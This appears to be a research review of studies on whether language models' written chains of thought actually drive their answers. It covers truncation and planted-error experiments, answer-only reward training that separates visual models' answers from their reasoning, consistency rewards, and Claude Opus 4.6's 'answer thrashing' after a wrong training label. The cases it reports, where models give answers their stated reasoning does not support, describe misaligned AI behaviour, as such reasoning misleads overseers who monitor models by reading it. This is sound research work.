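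In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. For the truncation test, the researchers deleted sentences from the end of the chain and asked the model to answer immediately. For the added-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence with an error, such as 20% in place of 24%, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain. With that error, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

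The researchers counted any change of answer, so the test measures whether the text influenced the answer, not whether the model gave the answer the text implied. In this example, the altered chain implied 6%, which is slightly closer to the correct option, 7.2%, than to 4.67%.

The last two columns of this table show the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points at which the researchers cut or altered the chain:

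| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Removing the whole chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but under 10% on the school science questions. Fewer science answers changed because the model could already answer most of those questions without reasoning.

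Some of the answer changes after a planted mistake probably weren't caused by the mistake. The model wrote a new continuation each time, with some randomness, and a model that gets 43% of questions right will often give different answers on different attempts. Lanham and colleagues don't report how often a new continuation changed the answer when there was no mistake. Later researchers reduced this problem by using only questions that the model had already answered correctly.

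The same researchers compared models of different sizes by how often reasoning changed their answers. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models also depended less on written reasoning, and every model depended on it less when the sums were easier. These comparisons measure how much a model needs its reasoning. A large model that can add 264 and 964 without a chain will also answer 1,228 with a correct one, but it might still follow a chain that contained an error.

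The benefit of reasoning seemed to come from its content. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with equally long rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than without reasoning. Rewording the chain barely changed accuracy.

### Seven changes to longer reasoning

Current reasoning models write much longer chains, in which they often check and revise their work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved and altered each model's own chain for each problem at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They tried seven alterations at each point and had the model continue each altered chain eight times, for a total of 168,000 continuations per model.

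In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. In one alteration, researchers inserted a false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the result of putting a 5 in front of it. The model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

The researchers counted a model as robust on an altered chain if at least five of its eight continuations reached the correct answer. By that standard, the models recovered from nearly all the alterations. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The results were similar on science and logic questions. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by the model's own reasoning.

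Recovery from the supposedly wrong steps may look a little better than it was, because a language model wrote them and some contain no error. In the example that von Recum and colleagues print for the problem above, the step is that the three-digit number is 500 plus the original number, which is 12 less than nine times the original. This step is correct, so the model being tested had nothing to recover from.

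Recovery depended more on which model continued the altered chain than on which model had started it. In one test, the researchers altered one model's chain and gave it to another model to continue. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems whichever model had started the chain, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% to 68%, even with chains that QwQ-32B had started.

Recovery often took a lot of extra text. This table shows the median change in the length of the reasoning across the nine models, calculated from the study's figures for each model:

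| Alteration | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +6% |
| The chain so far, reworded | −37% |
| An unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Random characters in one step | +18% |
| A wrong step | +16% |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% |
| The start of reasoning about another topic | +35% |

The average increase for the Wikipedia paragraph was over 200% at all five points, but two models with increases above 600% raised the average. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote about five times as much after a correct step, so its increases probably reflect something other than recovery.

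### Why rewording lowered accuracy

Rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, even though it kept the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues think this happened because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". A judge model labelled 15.3% of sentences in unaltered chains as expressing doubt, compared with 6.8% in the reworded text and 7.6% in the reasoning that the models wrote after it. So the models continued in the more confident style, and most of them stopped sooner. The other alterations increased doubt, but the increase faded within about five sentences.

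This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Rewording replaced everything up to the chosen point, while the other alterations changed a single step, and rewording may have removed more than expressions of doubt. Two of the nine models wrote far more after the rewording, not less.

In a more direct test, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each alteration on the logic questions. When the alteration was a rewording, this increased the share of chains on which models were robust by 3 percentage points at the earliest point and by 0.2 at the latest. One might expect a larger gain if missing doubt were the whole problem, though a single word can't restore the style of a whole chain. The biggest gain, about 21 points, came when the researchers had inserted the start of reasoning about another topic early in the chain.

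The 2023 model's accuracy hardly changed after rewording. Its chains were only a few sentences long and probably contained little self-checking to lose.

### The last line of the chain

Many chains end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." If researchers corrupt the end of such a chain, they may change the stated answer along with the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much this matters with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The models received a finished chain and only had to state the answer. Garcia corrupted parts of chains by swapping operators and raising numbers by one, so "The answer is 24" could become "The answer is 25".

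Corrupting the last third of the chain cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 97% to 21%, a drop of 76 percentage points. When the closing answer line was removed first and the rest of the reasoning was kept the same, the same corruption cut accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop 19 times smaller. Garcia gives the 76-point drop both for a set of 100 questions and for a matched set of 300, so it's unclear which questions the ratio is based on, but the difference is too large for this to matter much. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, removing the answer line reduced the drop from 17 points to 2.

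Garcia then gave models chains in which the reasoning and the last line disagreed. Qwen 2.5 3B was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the last line was correct. When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, it was right only 40% of the time. These are results from a larger set of tests with correct reasoning and a wrong last line:

| Model | Gave the wrong answer from the last line | Gave the correct answer |
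|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 14B | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1% | 94% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the first three models saw a more forceful wrong line than some of the others. The 100% also includes answers with the right digits but the wrong sign, and falls to 30% on a strict count. The fairest comparison by size is within the Qwen 2.5 family, using the ordinary wording. Those models followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The larger models still relied on the reasoning, at least on school arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter model answered only 30% of the questions correctly without a chain, so it couldn't have reached 94% by ignoring the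 chain it was given.

If the working in a chain of thought leads to 24 but the last line says 25, the chain supports two answers. A model that answers 25 contradicts the working but follows the conclusion, so these results shouldn't count as ordinary failures to follow a stated step. The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the end of the chain to a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated it only 2% of the time.

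Garcia proposes three controls for experiments of this kind:

- Check that the model does much better with the chain than with the question alone. Otherwise it may not need the chain.
- Record where the chain states its final answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

Researchers should also repeat the test with the answer line removed.

The criticism applies to part of Lanham and colleagues' results. They noted that the model nearly always stated its answer in the last few sentences of its reasoning. When they truncated the reasoning on AQuA, the model's answer seldom matched its original one until the last two sentences were restored, which they took as a sign that the answer depended on the reasoning. Some of this effect may have come from the model copying the stated answer. Copying is a harder way to explain the large differences between sets of questions, since the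 chains for all of them tended to end with an answer.

When a model has to answer immediately, as in Garcia's tests, the last line has the most influence. This is compatible with von Recum and colleagues' finding that early changes do the most harm, because their models carried on reasoning after the change. An early change left them with less sound work to return to, while a chain cut 90% of the way through may already contain the answer.

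### Steps written after the answer is settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to find the point at which a model has internally settled on its answer. A model processes text in many layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction of the next token. A technique called the logit lens converts an earlier layer's state in the same way. Li and colleagues used it to measure the probability of the correct answer at the end of each reasoning step. They counted the answer as settled if this probability was above 0.3, and checked whether the written chain had stated the answer yet.

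Across nine open-weight models and seven sets of questions, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0% of about 168,000 detections, the probability of the answer hardly changed during the step. The researchers interpret these as steps written after the model's answer was fixed.

The measure has weaknesses. It tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one. It also gives erratic results on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, where agreement was 90% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 19% for the 14B version and 90% for the 32B version. It's hard to see why the middle model would reason so differently, so it's more likely that the measure is sensitive to how each model writes its answers.

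To test whether models were using these steps, Li and colleagues replaced one in each of 1,733 chains with a similar step from a chain about another question. They kept the rest of the chain and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.002 (p = 0.78), a net loss of three or four answers. Replacing a neighboring step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 0.02, a statistically significantly larger drop.

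This is reasonable evidence that these steps contributed less than others, but a random step also contributed very little. A model can usually do without any one step if the rest of the chain is intact. The average also combines opposite effects. Replacing the step lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, but raised it by 9.7 points on puzzles about tracking swapped objects.

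A second test also gave mixed results. On several question sets with simple answers, cutting the chain at one of these steps led to better answers than cutting it at a neighboring step. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the choice between these steps made no difference. The model may still have been working out the answers to those harder questions when the answer's probability looked stable.

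### Repaired or unused

When a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have repaired the error, or it may not have been using the altered text. The difference matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. The simplest evidence of repair is an open correction in the continuation. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for such corrections after changing one step in a correct chain. A judge model sorted the continuations by whether they carried on with the original reasoning without mentioning the error, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

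| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | Silent | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
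| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors much more often on questions they found hard, and the kind of error mattered less than the difficulty. Gemma followed changed numbers in 3.9% of GSM8K chains but 64.5% of chains for harder arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The reasoning model, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, rarely followed errors on any of the three sets, which fits von Recum and colleagues' results.

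Part of the effect of difficulty may come from lucky guesses, because Jia and Mu used only questions that the model had answered correctly. If Llama either knew the answer to a four-option MMLU question or guessed at random, an accuracy of 40.8% would mean that about half its correct answers were guesses. A planted error can easily change a guessed answer. The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is also too high. Two people who checked a random sample found that many of the "followed" cases were scoring mistakes, and they put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the study's labels. The corrected rate was still higher than the rates on the other two sets.

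The split between silent and corrected answers is much less reliable. When Jia and Mu changed the judge's instructions, the share of Gemma's unchanged answers that the judge labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89%. The 89% came from the instructions that produced the closest match to the human readers' labels. So Gemma probably made few open corrections, and the 36.3% for MMLU is likely too high.

However, a model that doesn't mention altered text hasn't necessarily ignored it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted simple errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open-weight models. In one case, the error carried through to a conclusion of $20 in the reasoning, but the model then reverted to the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek-R1 models reverted in this way in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected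 the error in under 6%. Qwen3 4B reverted without a correction in 20.1% of cases and openly corrected the error in 42.7%.

These models could have ignored their reasoning and solved the question again. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving the model with only the faulty reasoning. Some answers were still correct, so the model must have taken the numbers from the reasoning and redone the faulty sum. This silent repair fits neither of the two simple explanations. The researchers also repeated the main experiment with new questions that weren't public, and the effect remained, so memorized answers can't explain it.

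They also found a pattern of internal activity that differed between answers after faulty reasoning and answers after sound reasoning. Strengthening this pattern made the models better at spotting errors, which suggests that the models represent something like "this is wrong" without writing it. Jia and Mu used a similar method to try to change how a model responded to an error, but had less success. At the strongest setting, they changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error, and in almost none of the cases where it had not.

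Models recover from planted errors far more easily than from their own. On GSM8K, when an unaltered chain reached a wrong conclusion, the model still gave the correct answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. This is to be expected, because a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it can't solve, while a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to fix. High recovery rates after planted errors are therefore weak evidence of how often a model will catch its own mistakes.

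### Whether models notice the edits

The method would be less trustworthy if models detected tampering with their reasoning and behaved differently as a result. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested for such detection in four large open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. They altered half the chains and asked the model whether its reasoning had been changed.

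Even when warned that the chain of thought might have been altered, the models detected changes only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so. On most of the science and exam questions, they couldn't reliably tell when the second half of the chain was missing. Without a warning, they performed at chance. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

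The researchers also told the models that one step had changed and asked which one. Accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or reworded step. For an inserted step unrelated to the problem, accuracy ranged from 42.5% for gpt-oss-120b to 89.5% for Qwen3.

These results make it unlikely that models in the earlier experiments kept their answers because they had recognized a test. They are weaker evidence about whether the models noticed mistakes, because none of the edits was designed to introduce one. A model can also fix an error such as "3 + 4 = 6" without suspecting tampering, by treating it as its own slip. Reasoning models are often good at finding such slips when asked. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 located the first wrong step in 91% of multistep arithmetic chains, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

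Napa and colleagues could test only models that let users write part of the reasoning. The companies behind the strongest closed models don't allow this, so outside researchers can't run most of these experiments on those models.

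## Visual reasoning models: answers that do not match the reasoning

Researchers can also leave a chain of thought unaltered and have a judge model compare its conclusion with the final answer. Much of this work covers models that answer questions about images. In an example from *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer in a photo was closer to the camera. It reasoned that the trailer was closer because it looked larger, then answered "traffic cone", which was correct.

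### Rates for four models

Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial questions, mathematics with diagrams, and visual puzzles, using a separate training run for each subject. The reward was for a correct answer and, with a small weight, the right format. The researchers collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training, then tested the finished models on five benchmarks. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer from each response, and judged whether they meant the same thing. This table shows how often the finished models' responses counted as inconsistent:

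| Model | CVBench (spatial) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.77% | 46.96% | 74.90% | 100% | 96.55% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.56% | 10.76% | 16.09% | 30.21% | 16.46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.43% | 25.52% | 10.05% | 32.71% | 31.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.08% | 15.80% | 9.89% | 16.29% | 12.54% |

These rates include both responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer and responses in which GPT-5 could find no conclusion in the reasoning. The second kind probably accounts for most of the extreme figures for the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B. It answered 51% of the PuzzleVQA questions correctly, yet all its responses were counted as inconsistent. It is more likely that its reasoning seldom named an option than that it argued for one option and chose another every time. Cao and colleagues don't report how many inconsistent responses lacked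 a conclusion, or whether people checked GPT-5's labels.

The answer options can also force a model to contradict its reasoning. In one problem, a line crosses two parallel lines, angle 1 is 50°, and the model has to find angle 2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned that the two angles are equal, which implies 50°. The options were 150°, 130°, 110° and 100°, so none matched this reasoning. The model chose 130°, the correct answer.

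### Why answer-only rewards can separate the two

Rewarding only the final answer can favor a model whose answers depart from its reasoning. Suppose a model's immediate impression of an image is right 70% of the time, while its written reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time. The model will get more reward by answering from its impression. A wrong label in the training data would also reward the model for reasoning to the correct answer and then switching to the wrong one.

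Cao and colleagues found evidence of this incentive. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning. Departing from the reasoning apparently didn't hurt accuracy either. Among Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses to PuzzleVQA, 78% of the inconsistent ones had a correct answer, compared with 75% of the consistent ones.

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.2% on seven spatial benchmarks when it answered directly and 59.7% when the prompt asked for reasoning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for correct answers and the right format. During the second stage, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while inconsistency between the reasoning and the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The final accuracy was only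 about a point higher than the original model's when it answered directly.

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) also measured inconsistency before and after answer-only training. It left out responses without a valid answer, so its figures are closer to contradiction rates than the figures in *CORA* are.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | Inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
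| Multiple choice, before | 51.76% | 5.88% | 49.40% |
| Multiple choice, after | 55.83% | 20.40% | 48.84% |
| Open-ended, before | 38.82% | 1.76% | 38.63% |
| Open-ended, after | 44.71% | 14.71% | 41.57% |

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by four points, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent fell slightly. The net gain therefore came entirely from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support.

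After training, however, only about 34% of inconsistent responses had the correct multiple-choice answer, compared with 61% of consistent ones. Jia and colleagues saw many cases in which the model reached one result in its reasoning, then chose a different option or guessed the nearest one. Such contradictions may simply be more common on questions the model can't solve.

The judge made some systematic errors. It had no access to the images, so it sometimes flagged an answer letter as inconsistent when the options appeared only in the image. It also flagged some responses that switched to a different answer with only a brief acknowledgment. But it flagged just 5.88% of multiple-choice responses before training, so at most that share were false detections. False detections could explain the rise to 20.40% after training only if training had made the responses much harder to judge.

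Answer-only training doesn't always increase inconsistency. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems without images, its inconsistency on the visual benchmarks fell from 5.04% to 3.44%. A model usually needs its written working to solve such problems, so training wouldn't reward ignoring it. The researchers note that GSM8K also differs from the image questions in other ways. The increase from training on image questions varies in size too, and in the run they compared with GSM8K, inconsistency reached only 8.24%.

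### Adding a reward for consistency

Cao and colleagues tried to correct the incentive by also rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Running GPT-5 on every training response would have been expensive, so they trained a small classifier on about 90,000 responses that GPT-5 had labelled. The classifier takes the question, reasoning and answer, and estimates the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. The consistency reward is that probability multiplied by a weight.

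In standard training, the researchers would add this to the reward for the task and convert the sum into an advantage within each group of responses. *CORA* instead normalizes the two rewards separately and then combines them:

$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_i^{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_i^{\text{cons}} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within the group. For mathematics and puzzles, α was 1 and β was 0.5. An invented group of four responses shows the difference, with a task reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

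| Response | Answer | Consistency reward | Advantage, summed | Advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| B | Correct | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| C | Wrong | 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.5 |
| D | Wrong | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1.5 |

When the rewards for correctness and consistency are summed, training barely favors a correct answer that doesn't match its reasoning over a wrong answer that does. Normalizing the two rewards separately strengthens that preference, giving more weight to correctness.

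How the rewards are combined matters even more once the model gets every answer in a group right, because only consistency then distinguishes the responses. If all four responses were correct, their advantages would be 1 or −1 with a summed reward, but 0.5 or −0.5 with separate normalization. Cao and colleagues think summing lets consistency dominate in this way late in training.

Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit this account. Each cell shows accuracy, then inconsistency:

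| Benchmark | No consistency reward | Summed | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.75% / 8.08% | 76.12% / 1.22% | 78.24% / 7.36% |
| MathVision | 12.99% / 15.80% | 14.08% / 10.60% | 17.00% / 8.28% |
| MathVista | 67.90% / 9.89% | 68.1% / 0.50% | 69.3% / 6.48% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.10% / 16.29% | 75.3% / 0.55% | 76.6% / 3.37% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.28% / 12.54% | 30.78% / 3.27% | 31.83% / 2.50% |

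Summing reduced inconsistency further on three of the five benchmarks, but separate normalization gave higher accuracy on all five. Most of the accuracy gains over training without the consistency reward were small.

The MathVision figures are doubtful. Cao and colleagues give 15.80% as the share of inconsistent responses from training without the consistency reward, but 60.7% in a separate breakdown. The two figures would be compatible if just over half of the responses were unreadable, and the breakdown counted these as inconsistent while the 15.80% figure excluded them. Many responses may have been cut off, because the limit for mathematics was 512 tokens. The accuracy of 12.99% is also about half of what Jia and colleagues measured for the untrained model on a sample of MathVision questions.

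### What the consistency reward changed

Across four models and five benchmarks, the consistency reward lowered inconsistency in 17 of 20 cases. Two of the three exceptions were for Qwen2-VL-2B. On MathVision, its inconsistency rose from 46.96% to 54.78% and its accuracy fell from 15.36% to 11.71%. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, it became slightly more inconsistent. The third exception was Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MathVista, where inconsistency rose from 10.05% to 15.08%, although accuracy improved.

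Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write reasoning too empty for the reward to improve. Separate normalization may make this worse. If a model's responses to a question all have consistency rewards between 0.01 and 0.02, dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages, even if they are only noise from the classifier. The classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels 97% of the time on puzzles but only 81% of the time on mathematics.

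The PuzzleVQA results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show what changed when the reward worked:

| Response | Without consistency reward | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | 62.55% | 73.55% |
| Correct but inconsistent | 12.90% | 2.85% |
| Wrong but consistent | 20.95% | 22.65% |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 3.60% | 0.95% |

Accuracy rose by only about one point. The main effect was that the model's reasoning now supported its correct answers. The model may have learned to use its reasoning, or to write reasoning that suits an answer it would have given anyway. Altering the reasoning would help distinguish these possibilities, but Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

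Reasoning can match the answer and still be wrong. After training with the consistency reward, the model solved the parallel-lines problem by claiming that the angles are corresponding angles and therefore add up to 180°. This is false, because corresponding angles are equal, but it leads to 130°, so the reasoning now agrees with the answer.

### Other ways to reward consistency

GPT-5 supplied the labels for the classifier in *CORA* and judged the final results, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning GPT-5's biases. Kancheti and colleagues reduced this problem by using a Qwen model as judge during training and GPT-5.4 for the final evaluation. They rewarded consistency only when the answer was correct, so that the model couldn't gain from wrong answers that matched its reasoning. They also rewarded accurate descriptions of the image. The weight on each of these rewards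 rose whenever the model fell short of that reward's target, which was 95% for consistency.

Inconsistency fell from 26.1% to 1.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. With the consistency reward alone, inconsistency was 0.5% and accuracy 66.2%. The researchers report almost perfect agreement between judges (a kappa of 0.997) on whether answers were right, not on consistency.

When they added consistency and image-related rewards to the task reward before normalizing, inconsistency was 4.2% and accuracy 65.0%. So they too found separate normalization better for accuracy. Unlike in *CORA*, it was also better for consistency, perhaps because they gave consistency more weight. Kancheti and colleagues argue that summing can cancel a reward that is the same for every response in a group. But separate normalization also turns such a reward into zero, so this can't explain why it did better.

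Some methods need no judge during training. For video questions, *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used a slowly updated copy of the model to estimate how likely each response's reasoning was to lead to its answer. Correct responses earned a bonus if this likelihood was high compared with others in their group. Consistency was 57.9% after answer-only training and 82.4% with the bonus. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the answer options after the model had answered, then asked it to choose again using the same reasoning. This method penalizes disagreement between reasoning and answer, including choices that depend on the order of the options, but it works only for multiple-choice questions.

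Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, studied a task in which the model draws a box around an object that suits a person's need, such as something to hold soapy water. After training that rewarded only the position of the box, 15.8% of the newly corrected boxes came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training. Some of these cases may be naming errors rather than contradictions. In one example, the model drew the box around tissue paper but called it a sponge, so the reasoning may have been about the boxed object all along.

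Sun and colleagues also found that a consistency reward wasn't enough by itself to improve the model's reasoning. On requests for objects in their typical uses, the model named the right object in its reasoning 83.7% of the time with the box reward alone and 83.1% with the consistency reward added. The figure rose to 86.6% when they also rewarded reasoning that made the correct box more probable.

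### Text models in safety evaluations

Judges have found inconsistent responses from text models too. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the responses of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b in safety evaluations. Most of these questions had no single right answer, so the judge looked only at whether the response followed from the reasoning. It sorted inconsistent responses into six types:

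| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent |
| Reasoning reversal | The answer goes against the conclusion |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points in the reasoning |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have led to the answer |

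Only reversal clearly contradicts the conclusion. Inconsistency ranged from 0% to 26% across the models and tests, but in most inconsistent cases the reasoning was missing or perfunctory. Gemini had the highest rate, 26%, on questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. Google's software returned only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may be why the reasoning looked thin. On open-ended moral questions, the rates were about 1% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 10% for gpt-oss-120b.

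Santano tested the judge on 60 transcripts, after editing many of them to create a particular inconsistency. When the judge flagged a transcript, it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 71% of the inconsistent ones. It caught none of the five examples of contradictory reasoning. It correctly passed all 15 transcripts in the consistent category, but with so few, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 18%, enough to produce many of the detections.

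One of the printed detections looks like a false alarm. A user asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill organisms. gpt-oss-120b ended its reasoning by planning a brief refusal, then refused in one sentence. The judge called this abandonment because the model had earlier considered adding general ethical advice.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

Reasoning can also be too inconclusive to determine the answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models, including versions of the same model with and without thinking, about facts that a supplied document contradicted. For obscure facts, one prompt introduced the document after the model's first answer, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

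The reasoning in these pairs was nearly as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Similarity in meaning, measured on a scale with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.784 in these pairs and 0.817 in pairs with the same answer. Random pairs of responses to different questions averaged 0.140. In two responses to a question about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was an astronomer who had discovered a comet in 1965 and that he taught guitar. It partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other.

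The method makes the reasoning look more alike than it was, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. These phrases often showed which source the model had decided to trust. The reasoning about Seki also differed at the decisive point. In one response, Claude suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, while in the other it noted that the claim didn't fit what it knew. Each answer followed from its own reasoning, even though most of the text was the same.

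Direct contradictions were very rare in this study. Jeripity Venkata searched 2,263 responses that accepted the document's claim and confirmed only one (0.04%) in which the model had concluded in its reasoning that the document was wrong.

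## Claude Opus 4.6: working out one answer and writing another

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a clear case of a model contradicting its own reasoning. In a transcript from training, the model works out that a triangle's area is 24 cm², keeps writing 48, complains about it and finally submits 48. Anthropic calls this behavior "answer thrashing". When a judge model reports a contradiction, it is often less clear whether the reasoning really implied a different answer.

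### The transcript

The model has reduced the problem to one equation for the area *S*:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives *S* = 24. The model instead writes 48, followed by a check mark and a comment that this is interesting. It then redoes the multiplication, gets 24 and accepts it, but still gives 48 as its final answer.

From then on, the model alternates between 24 and 48 in its reasoning. It repeatedly writes 48, "by accident" in its words, then apologizes, corrects itself in capital letters and writes that a demon may have possessed it. It ends its reasoning by writing that it will type 48 because its fingers are clearly possessed too. Its two-line response correctly derives *S* = 24, then gives the area as 48 in a box.

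The working implies 24, which is also the correct answer, so 48 is a contradiction but not a reversion.

A judge could still label this response as consistent if it looked only at the end of the reasoning, where the model says it will answer 48, as it then does. Checking the calculation would reveal the contradiction. The same ambiguity arose in Garcia's chains whose last line disagreed with the working. Here the response repeats the calculation directly above the boxed answer, so the contradiction is clear even without the reasoning.

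The model's commentary correctly shows that 48 didn't come from the calculation, but the causes it gives for the number (accidents, a demon and the model's fingers) don't explain where it did come from.

### A wrong label in the training data

Anthropic traces this behavior to a wrong label, which marked 48 as the correct answer during training. The model therefore earned more reward for writing 48 than for writing 24. Anthropic believes that the model memorized the rewarded answer but could still work out the right one, and that the two conflicted. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

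Anthropic doesn't give the formula behind these rewards, but the one from DeepSeek-R1 shows how such a label could take hold. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and 15 of them answer 24 while one answers 48. With 48 as the label, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the advantages are

$$A_{48} = \frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx 3.87, \qquad A_{24} = \frac{0 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx -0.26$$

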